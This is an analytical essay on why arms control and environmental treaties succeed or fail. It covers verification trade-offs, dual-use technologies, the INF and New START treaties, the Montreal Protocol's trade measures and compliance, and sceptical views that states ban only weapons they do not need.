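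The superpowers faced the same choice from the start of the Cold War. In a 1951 report, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. In the early 1980s, the two governments discussed eliminating intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to escape satellites. The Americans demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". They then realised Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American factories, and concluded they could not accept their own proposal.

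Negotiators found a narrower arrangement in the second round of talks, between 1985 and 1987. The proposed treaty would ban the Soviet SS-20 missile but allow the similar SS-25, which the Soviet Union made in the same plant. The United States devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders decided that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. Better inspection methods clearly helped, but Gorbachev's rise to power may have helped too, since a leader who wants an agreement may judge the same risks to be smaller.

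Coe and Vaynman estimate that almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries took place during the arms races in these three settings. The trade-off did not cause all of that spending, because states would have kept large forces even under ambitious treaties. Coe and Vaynman chose the three settings for their variety, not at random, and they claim only that the trade-off explains a substantial part of the failures to agree.

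### When civilian and military uses look alike

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace the difference to two properties that nearly every technology has to some degree.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people make it, where and how they use it, and how quickly a civilian version could become a weapon. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, the parties to an agreement need closer inspections.

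Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many uses. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes more secrets, because the same equipment is in other weapons, on many bases, and in commercial products that a competitor would like to copy.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons. Five of them changed so much over time that they count as two episodes each, for 29 episodes in all. The table shows the prospects for agreement that Vaynman and Volpe expected and the number of episodes that led to one.

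| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects, with few obstacles: 2 of 2 | Modest prospects, as states need inspections but can tolerate them: 3 of 6 |
| **High integration** | Modest prospects, as inspections are risky but less necessary: 16 of 16 | Worst prospects, as states need inspections but cannot tolerate them: 1 of 5 |

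The two episodes with the best prospects for agreement are long-range rockets since 1970 and early space technology. Vaynman and Volpe call the category with the worst prospects the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biological technology since 1953. Of these, only biological technology has an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. They expect artificial intelligence to belong in the dead zone too.

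Three of the six technologies with low integration that are hard to tell apart have agreements: nuclear, chemical and pre-1953 biological technology. Early firearms, early long-range rockets and hypersonic vehicles do not. The sixteen that are easy to tell apart and widely used are mostly conventional weapons such as tanks, aircraft and warships. Victors imposed three of those agreements on defeated countries. In the other thirteen episodes, states either relied on their own intelligence or restricted where and when inspectors could go. The Korean armistice, for example, allowed inspectors to count weapons only at certain ports of entry.

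Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The counts support the part about distinguishability better than the part about integration. States reached agreements in all 18 episodes where military uses were easy to recognise, but in only 4 of the 11 where they were not. They reached agreements slightly more often for widely used technologies (17 of 21 episodes) than for niche ones (5 of 8). Integration seems to affect what kind of inspection states will accept more than whether they agree.

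An agreement also counts in this test even if it restrains very little. Some treaties have restricted tanks in particular regions, but most states can build as many as they like. The figure of 16 out of 16 therefore does not mean that states have brought conventional weapons under control.

### Missiles and satellites

Long-range rockets are a useful test because they moved from one cell of the table to another. In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missile forces at existing levels. The Soviet Union then launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. The United States wanted to inspect the sites used for both purposes, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. In May 1972 the two governments signed the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which froze the number of missile launchers without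 any inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. They point out that satellites could detect the silos and submarines that launched missiles but not the missiles themselves, and that SALT I limited launchers. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that American analysts became able to tell the Soviet missile and space programmes apart because the rockets changed. American satellites had found the main Soviet space sites by 1962, but analysts could not yet separate the two programmes. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. Analysts could distinguish the programmes by 1971, and their report that year attributed this to differences in the rockets and launch sites, not to better cameras.

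The two explanations are compatible, but there is a third. In 1964 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972 it had caught up. Comparing the two negotiations cannot show which of these changes mattered most.

Space technology moved in the opposite direction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no system for inspecting satellites. American officials thought they could recognise a weapon in orbit by their own means, because satellites then did only a few things and military ones were distinctive. During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock, and a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. Meanwhile, armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites for navigation, communications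 and mapping.

The superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but could not prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it was impossible to verify a complete ban, because spacecraft with other missions could attack satellites. It also said that inspections could reveal too much about American systems.

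Some scholars blame these failures on worsening relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled before then, and that in June 1979 the same two governments signed SALT II, a treaty on missiles. This comparison is some of their best evidence, because the political climate was the same for both negotiations. Their evidence is weaker for the 1980s, when the Reagan administration was planning missile defences that a ban might have restricted. The administration may therefore have used verification as a convenient reason to refuse one.

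States can sometimes avoid the problem by restricting what each country does instead of what it owns. In 2022 the United States pledged not to test missiles by destroying satellites, and more than thirty other countries have made the same promise. Countries can check this without inspecting spacecraft, because such a test leaves a cloud of debris that they can track. But the pledge still allows each country to keep its anti-satellite missiles.

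### Nuclear plants and chemical factories

Nuclear technology, like spacecraft, is hard to classify as civilian or military. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". States nevertheless accept regular inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

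Vaynman and Volpe argue that nuclear inspections expose few other secrets because nuclear technology has low integration, meaning that nuclear plants stand apart from most other military and industrial activity. An inspector who visits one learns little about a country's army, air force or other industries. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they raised no wider danger to the country's security. They also thought inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

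States are especially protective of military sites. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested the explosives needed to set off a bomb. Critics called this a serious gap. Coe and Vaynman respond that Iran might have rejected an agreement that closed it, because inspectors at those bases could have helped the United States choose targets.

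The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also has inspectors, although chemical plants are far more common than nuclear ones and many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Inspections threatened few military secrets because the armed forces used chemical weapons for only a few purposes. But chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect the many commercial secrets they could expose.

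Governments also had doubts. In 1984 the US defence secretary's office wanted to propose unrestricted access to all military and government sites. The State Department, the military chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose rules it could not accept. Until the second half of the 1980s, the Soviet Union wanted inspections to be voluntary, but it then began to accept compulsory ones.

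The convention's answer is "managed access". Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The host must let the inspectors in, but it may cover equipment, remove confidential papers and negotiate over which rooms they enter. International inspectors also visit chemical plants routinely. In the convention's first 25 years, no member demanded a special inspection of another, so this part of the system remained untested.

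### Is verification the real obstacle?

The researchers who judged how distinguishable and integrated each technology was already knew which ones had agreements, so they could have, even unintentionally, made their judgements fit the outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe tried to limit this risk by writing rules for choosing technologies and a codebook for assessing them. Under the codebook, researchers should assess each technology before they record any agreements, then check whether drawing its boundaries differently would change the result.

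Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that would have made the theory look better. Semiconductors and internal combustion engines, for example, are widely used, hard to classify and not covered by arms control agreements. They excluded these technologies because states had little reason to limit them.

These precautions still left room for judgment. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical technology and modern biological technology as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with the two kinds of use hard to tell apart. Yet they put only biological technology in the dead zone, where the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, fits their theory. If they had put it with chemical technology, where they expect states to accept inspections, the convention would have counted against their theory.

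A broader objection is that disputes over inspections may hide a lack of political will. A government that does not want an agreement can demand inspections it knows its rival will refuse. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes did this during the Cold War to look more reasonable than the Soviet Union. Public arguments about verification are therefore weak evidence that verification was the real obstacle. Internal documents are better evidence, and many of those Coe and Vaynman cite show officials weighing what inspections would reveal.

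Coe and Vaynman also argue that domestic politics matters largely because of the trade-off. Without the trade-off, a government could satisfy its most suspicious critics by agreeing to whatever inspections they demanded. This assumes that the critics would accept an agreement if they were sure the other side would comply, but some may want superiority or object to any dealings with the rival. Vaynman and Volpe, more modestly, accept that politics and the balance of power matter, and suggest that these matter most when the technology itself presents few obstacles.

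### When domestic politics opens the way

Vaynman's later book about when rivals turn to formal agreements gives politics a larger role. She argues that agreements become more likely when political change inside a country, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, makes other governments less sure what it will do. Those governments only need to think that their old assessment of the country may be out of date, even if they don't believe the change is for the better.

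Suppose that having no restraint is worth 0 to a state. Restraint without monitoring is worth 10 if its rival complies and −20 if the rival cheats. Exchanging reports slightly reduces the benefit of restraint but limits the damage from cheating, so the payoffs become 9.5 and −12. Inspections expose more secrets but catch cheating early, so the payoffs become 6 and −4.

| Chance that the rival would comply | No monitoring | Reports | Inspections | Best choice |
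|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 5.5 | Informal restraint |
| 80% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 | Agreement with reports |
| 50% | −5.0 | −1.3 | 1.0 | Agreement with inspections |
| 10% | −17.0 | −9.9 | −3.0 | No agreement |

A state may seek a treaty when it becomes less certain about whether its rival will cheat. If it had trusted the rival completely and so had no need for a treaty, it may now want a formal agreement with some exchange of information, which Vaynman calls hedging. If it had been sure the rival would cheat and so saw no point in a treaty, it may now try one with strict inspections, which she calls risking.

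Vaynman's main illustration of risking is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met in Miami to settle what inspections to require. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections meant for American policy. The two governments signed the treaty three months later, and she thinks their doubts about each other probably helped.

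Leaders, cabinets and public moods change so often that almost any agreement must follow some such change. The theory therefore depends on whether agreements are more common after these changes than at other times, and Vaynman finds that on average they are. Political change can also end agreements. The United States withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018, the year after a new president took office, and from the INF Treaty in 2019.

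Vaynman wrote or co-wrote all three studies, so they don't independently confirm that monitoring is important. They do explain different things. The trade-off and a technology's properties determine which agreements are possible, while political change helps determine when governments try to reach one.

### The end of New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) shows how much politics can matter even when weapons are relatively easy to monitor. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges.

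Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, claiming that American and NATO support for Ukraine made the required inspections impossible (Breaking Defense, 2026). Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian nuclear bomber base in December 2022, and President Putin objected to letting Americans inspect such places. His complaint may have been partly a pretext, but it also fits the transparency-security trade-off, since inspections are more dangerous to a country at war when the inspectors come from its enemy's main supporter.

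Each government then relied on its own intelligence to check that the other was keeping to the caps. In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me" (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). But his government never replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). For the first time in decades, no binding agreement limited the two largest nuclear arsenals.

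No new technology had made the missiles harder to find or count. The German broadcaster DW (2026) reports that Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and wanted a modern replacement. He also wanted any new deal to include China, which has a much smaller arsenal and has shown little interest in limits before it catches up. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the United States and Russia reportedly agreed to keep talking about a successor, but both seemed ready to deploy more nuclear weapons in the meantime.

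## How did the Montreal Protocol make joining pay?

The governments that negotiated over the ozone layer in the 1980s largely avoided the main obstacle to arms control, because a country can report how much refrigerant its factories make without revealing military secrets. They still faced free riding, because the ozone layer protects every country, including those that damage it, and the chemicals destroying it, CFCs, were cheap and useful. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 addressed this by making it expensive to stay out.

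### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they are stable and don't burn or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that this stability also lets CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine sets off a chain of reactions that destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

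An executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told American senators that the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer was "purely speculative". But the American public was worried enough to cut its demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most sprays. European governments refused to follow. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes much of this refusal to industry, above all to the influence of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), another large producer, on the British government. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but not to any cuts.

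Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Sunstein thinks this "ozone hole" transformed the talks, partly because it was easy to picture. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied that it influenced them, since nobody yet knew what had caused it. An expert panel set up by NASA named CFCs as the main cause only in 1988, after governments had signed the protocol. Both accounts may be right if the hole alarmed voters and companies more than it changed the delegates' arguments.

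In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported an international limit on CFCs. It said that, with the right incentives, substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years. Its reasons remain unclear, but Sunstein suggests that it worried about its reputation and expected to beat foreign rivals in the market for substitutes. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and were best placed to make the replacements, so a treaty could create a new market for them to replace the one they lost.

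### What the United States stood to gain

In the Reagan administration, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) favoured seeking deep cuts, while the budget office was sceptical. A study by the president's economic advisers helped settle the argument by finding that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls. The EPA's own estimates, which Sunstein reproduces, supported the same conclusion.

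| | No controls | United States cuts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | None | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | None | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The EPA's estimate of the benefits depends on forecasts of cancer cases as far ahead as 2165 and on how much weight to give lives that far in the future. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the United States would have gained by making cuts on its own. In the two-state model, it was a state that does better by holding back whatever its rival does. Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a standard prisoner's dilemma.

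But if the United States had acted alone, it would only have delayed the loss of ozone. As other countries' emissions grew, almost as much ozone would have disappeared by 2100 as with no controls at all. Getting everyone else to join was worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States and added nothing to its estimated costs, so it had good reason to threaten or pay other countries to join.

### Closing the market to outsiders

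The American negotiators wanted a 95% cut in CFCs, the Europeans wanted a freeze, and they settled on a 50% cut. The original text, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to freeze production and consumption at about 1986 levels, then cut them by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. The treaty would take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no government risked making the cuts while most of the market stayed outside the treaty.

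Article 4 required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members would later stop importing non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and would consider banning their goods made with CFCs, which then included much of the world's electronics. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it was obeying the treaty's limits.

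Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* why other countries believed the threat, even though penalties usually hurt those who impose them too. By keeping out foreign CFCs, a member prevented leakage, in which production moves to countries outside the treaty and undoes the members' cuts. Members therefore had their own reason to carry out the threat, and Barrett reports that they never needed to.

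A small example shows how such a threat can lead more states to join. Suppose there are twenty states, joining costs each of them 10, and each member closes its market to non-members, which adds 1 to the cost of staying out. Every state benefits from a thicker ozone layer whether or not it joins, so that benefit does not affect its choice.

| Other states that have joined | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Better choice |
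|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Stay out |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | Join |
| 19 | 19 | 10 | Join |

A country is better off joining once more than ten others have joined. There are two equilibria, one in which no country joins and one in which every country does, and the tipping point between them is ten members.

Payments can get a treaty past that point. Suppose six states join for their own reasons, as the United States had reason to do. The seventh would lose 4 by joining, because it would pay 10 to avoid a cost of 6. The eighth would lose 3, the ninth 2 and the tenth 1. The eleventh would break even, and the rest would gain. A fund of slightly more than 10 could therefore bring in all fourteen remaining states, if they decide one at a time and do not hold out for more. Without the trade restrictions, each of the fourteen would need a payment of 10, or 140 in all.

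### South Korea, India and China

South Korea had good reason to stay out. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), its CFC production rose from 36% of domestic consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened access to its main markets in the United States and Europe. South Korea joined in 1992. It had other reasons to join, including the prospect of financial help, so the trade threat may not have been decisive.

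India and China were harder to persuade. They used few CFCs but expected to use many more as people bought refrigerators, and they pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90% of its CFCs. The danger was also not shared evenly, since the skin cancers mainly threaten people with light skin. The treaty already gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but India and China wanted money too.

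In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million in case India and China joined, which both did. The OECD judges that the fund was critical in bringing them in, and that the trade restrictions then made joining worthwhile for practically everyone else. It calls this an "accelerator factor", though it concedes that nobody can measure how much each inducement contributed.

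These payments were small compared with what the rich countries stood to gain. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) attributes the rich countries' ability to pay poorer ones to this gap between benefits and costs. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund had supported more than 8,600 projects by 2024. However, the extra time allowed China's consumption of CFCs and related chemicals called halons to nearly double between 1986 and 1994, while American consumption fell to nothing.

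### Smugglers and a rogue gas

South Korea's rapid progress shows that CFCs were not hard to make, but making them on a useful scale took a chemical plant. Most customers were companies that sold their products openly and shipped them through customs, so members could restrict access by watching a few producers and the trade between countries. Each government reports its production, imports and exports every year.

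Some trade escaped this control. In the 1990s smugglers supplied owners of old air conditioners and refrigerators in rich countries, often by passing off new CFCs as recycled ones, which remained legal. The OECD cites an estimate that 20,000 tonnes were smuggled a year. That was a small amount compared with the more than one million tonnes of CFCs and halons that countries consumed in 1986. The OECD also cites a report that for a time only cocaine had a higher street value in Miami. In 1997 the members agreed to require licences for all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals.

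A more serious violation came after 2010, when the ban on making CFCs for almost all uses became worldwide. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and colleagues used air measurements to show that emissions of CFC-11 were rising. CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a known rate, so scientists can calculate global emissions from its concentration in the air.

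Researchers then looked for the source with instruments at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which detect pollution blown in from eastern China. They combined the readings with models of how air moves and traced much of the increase to that region. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* puts the share at roughly half, and *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* at around 60%. Manufacturers had probably used the gas to make insulating foam, according to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*.

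The Chinese government cracked down on production. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn, Rigby and colleagues, 2021) used data from the same two stations to track the results. Science News reports that by 2019 global emissions had returned to their average level for 2008 to 2012, and that eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall. NOAA (2021) concludes that the world avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

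Scientists could detect the violation without entering a Chinese factory, just as they could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere without entering the Soviet Union. But emissions had been rising for about five years before scientists raised the alarm, and they never traced all of the increase to a source. The University of Bristol reports that the treaty's members have since begun extending monitoring to more regions. Members also have to watch for emissions from CFCs that the treaty still lets factories make as ingredients for other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline* finds signs that unreported production of this kind has grown.

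### Why Kyoto had no tipping point

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also set national limits, but on greenhouse gases. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012, and set no limits for developing countries. The United States never ratified it. Prominent studies suggested that the country would pay more than it gained even if every member complied. Sunstein doesn't endorse those studies, but argues that American politicians of both parties believed the treaty was a bad deal.

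Countries lost nothing by staying out of the Kyoto Protocol, and could even gain if energy-intensive industries moved to them. Members that missed their targets also lost little, because the penalty was a larger cut in the next period, and each country could bargain over its next target or refuse to accept one. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving.

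Adding trade restrictions might not have been enough. In the example above, if joining costs 20 instead of 10, it never pays, because a state that stays out of a treaty with nineteen members loses only 19. Heavier restrictions could raise that loss, but Barrett warns that they might start a trade war. They would also be hard to design, because customs officers can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs but can't tell how much coal went into making a steel beam. The Montreal Protocol's members met the same problem in 1993, when they gave up on restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

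### Did it succeed only because it was cheap?

A sceptic could say that the Montreal Protocol's terms hardly mattered because giving up CFCs cost so little. Sunstein provides much of the evidence for this. The United States expected to gain about $170 for every dollar it spent, and many countries cut their CFC emissions earlier and further than the treaty required. If states accept only cheap agreements, the protocol may be no exception.

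Barrett replies that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. In 1987, American goods and services that depended on CFCs were worth $28 billion a year, and industries insisted that no acceptable alternatives existed. The treaty helped change this by promising a worldwide market to any company that developed one. That effect is hard to measure. The OECD says substitutes arrived faster and more cheaply than governments had expected, whereas Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* finds that American costs were close to the EPA's estimates. The treaty clearly cost less than industry had feared, as the EPA had expected from the start.

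The ratio of benefits to costs was much lower for the world as a whole than for the United States. Sunstein, citing a Canadian study, puts the global cost at $235 billion up to 2060 and the benefits at about $1.1 trillion, or nearly $5 for every dollar spent. The American and global ratios cover different periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the American figures are a poor guide to the costs and benefits other governments faced. European governments wanted only a freeze in 1987, and India and China would not join without payment.

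Low costs therefore explain why some rich countries were willing to start, while the treaty's terms better explain why nearly everyone followed. Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable", and without them the terms would have been much more expensive to apply. In the twenty-state example, having six willing states reduces the payments needed to about 10. If no state were willing to join for its own reasons, someone would have to pay the first ten a total of 55, and no state would have an obvious reason to provide the money.

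## Do states give up only the weapons they do not need?

The United States stood to gain from giving up CFCs whatever other countries did. Sceptics suspect that most weapons agreements are similar, and that governments give up only weapons they have little use for. Trager argues that the bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier to reach because some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they already had. He also argues that only the chemical treaty has inspectors because armies expected chemical weapons to be more effective than biological ones.

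### What good compliance can hide

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) made the best-known version of this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states usually keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violators. The Chayeses concluded that states mostly violate treaties because the rules are vague or because they lack the means to comply, and that helping them works better than threatening them.

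Downs and his co-authors replied that states may comply because their treaties require so little of them. They judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. As a treaty gets deeper, members gain more by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties.

Suppose a state plans to build 90 missiles and loses *x*²/100 in value if it gives up *x* of them. Other states catch half of all violations, and a violator keeps its extra missiles even when caught.

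| Agreed cap | Missiles given up | Gain from cheating | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | 40 | 16 | 32 |
| 0 | 90 | 81 | 162 |

The state would comply perfectly with a cap of 100, which would change nothing. A cap of 50 would change a great deal, but only if the other states could impose a penalty of 32.

The argument doesn't show that every treaty requires little beyond what states would have done anyway. A missile cap that doesn't constrain a government today may still restrain a later one that wants more missiles.

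In the two-state model, military usefulness is the advantage *a* that a state gains by racing alone. Joint restraint is an equilibrium when *p*₁*L* > *a*, which can be true because the danger is large or because the advantage is small. If the advantage in the earlier example were 1 instead of 10, restraint would require each state's loss from a catastrophe to be above 10 instead of above 100. States can therefore agree to ban a nearly useless weapon even if it endangers hardly anyone.

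The sceptical explanation needs evidence from before the agreement about how useful the weapon was, such as what generals asked for and what armies bought. Otherwise it is circular, because it treats the fact that states gave up a weapon as proof that they did not need it.

### Three declarations from 1899

At The Hague in 1899, delegates from 26 states adopted declarations against gas shells, expanding bullets and explosives dropped from balloons. Each declaration applied only in wars between its members and stopped applying if a non-member joined the fighting.

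The ban on bombing from balloons was shallow. A committee first approved a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American artillery officer, persuaded the conference to limit it to five years. He argued that existing balloons could not be steered and dropped bombs at random, but that better aircraft might one day hit military targets precisely and shorten wars. By the time governments renewed the ban in 1907, airships could be steered, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign. Italian airmen bombed Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War.

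The rule against expanding bullets lasted much better. Britain had made such bullets at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, and refused to join the rule until 1907. Its delegate, Sir John Ardagh, defended the bullets as necessary in colonial wars, claiming that ordinary ones did not stop a charging enemy. They mattered less between European armies, because an ordinary rifle wound usually takes a soldier out of the fight. Many police forces still use expanding bullets, partly because they are less likely to pass through the target and hit a bystander.

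Few people in 1899 knew what gas could do. Alfred Mahan, an American naval delegate, refused to support the ban because nobody had yet developed a practical gas shell. He also saw no reason to think that gas was crueller than sinking a ship at night and drowning its crew. In April 1915, with the armies stuck in trenches, Germany released chlorine near Ypres from canisters, which the declaration did not cover. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, in violation of the declaration. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war.

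The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germs in war but let states keep both. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate with the same weapons, so the protocol was largely a promise not to use them first. Italy had ratified the protocol when it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas but did not use them against one another on the battlefield. Iraq later used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and Syria used it in its civil war.

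In most of these cases the victims could not retaliate with gas, which suggests that fear of retaliation protected the great powers more than the protocol did. That fear still reflects a shared risk, since gas was less attractive when both sides could suffer from it.

### Bans since 1995

In October 1995 states banned blinding lasers, which already existed but which no army had used widely. A Chinese state company had offered one for sale that year, and the United States, which had opposed a ban until September, cancelled one of its own programmes days before the conference adopted the ban. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, such as rangefinders, and had reason to fear that cheap blinding lasers would spread and disable their own pilots. They therefore lost little, but China and the United States, which had working devices, did give something up.

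The campaign against antipersonnel mines openly argued that armies could do without them. A study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross and published in 1996 covered 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which the mines had played a major part in the outcome. The treaty banning the mines opened for signature in December 1997, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined only in 2012.

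Those five countries have also not joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. The ban allows weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target and disarms itself if it fails. Some European armies already owned artillery shells of this kind, so they could keep their best weapons while giving up older ones.

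A ban may also change the conduct of states that stay out of it. *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) argues that the mine treaty influenced American policy although the United States never joined. The evidence is mixed. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, but it had already stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, and it agreed to send them to Ukraine in 2024. It had begun sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023.

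The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 required the least change from the states that joined it. Gupta and colleagues trace it to a group formed in 1998 by Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, none of which had nuclear weapons by then. Almost all the treaty's members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. NATO countries stayed out because their alliance relies on American nuclear weapons. By Downs's measure, the treaty is shallow for its members and would be deep only for the nuclear powers, which have not joined.

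The sceptical explanation fits most of these bans, but of the weapons involved, only nuclear ones threaten the whole world. The explanation fits the INF Treaty of 1987 less well, because the superpowers destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it, many of them new and expensive. Each government valued its own missiles but gained more from the removal of the other's.

### When the need came back

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several of its neighbours decided they needed mines again. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland announced on 1 April that it planned to leave too. Its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, described Russia as a long-term danger, though not an immediate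 military threat to Finland.

| State | Vote in parliament | Left the mine treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June 2025 (lower house) | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty, on 6 March 2025, and gave the same reason. The other four had never joined it. A withdrawal from the mine treaty cannot take effect while the departing state is at war, which gives a worried government a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Several members said it had no right to do so.

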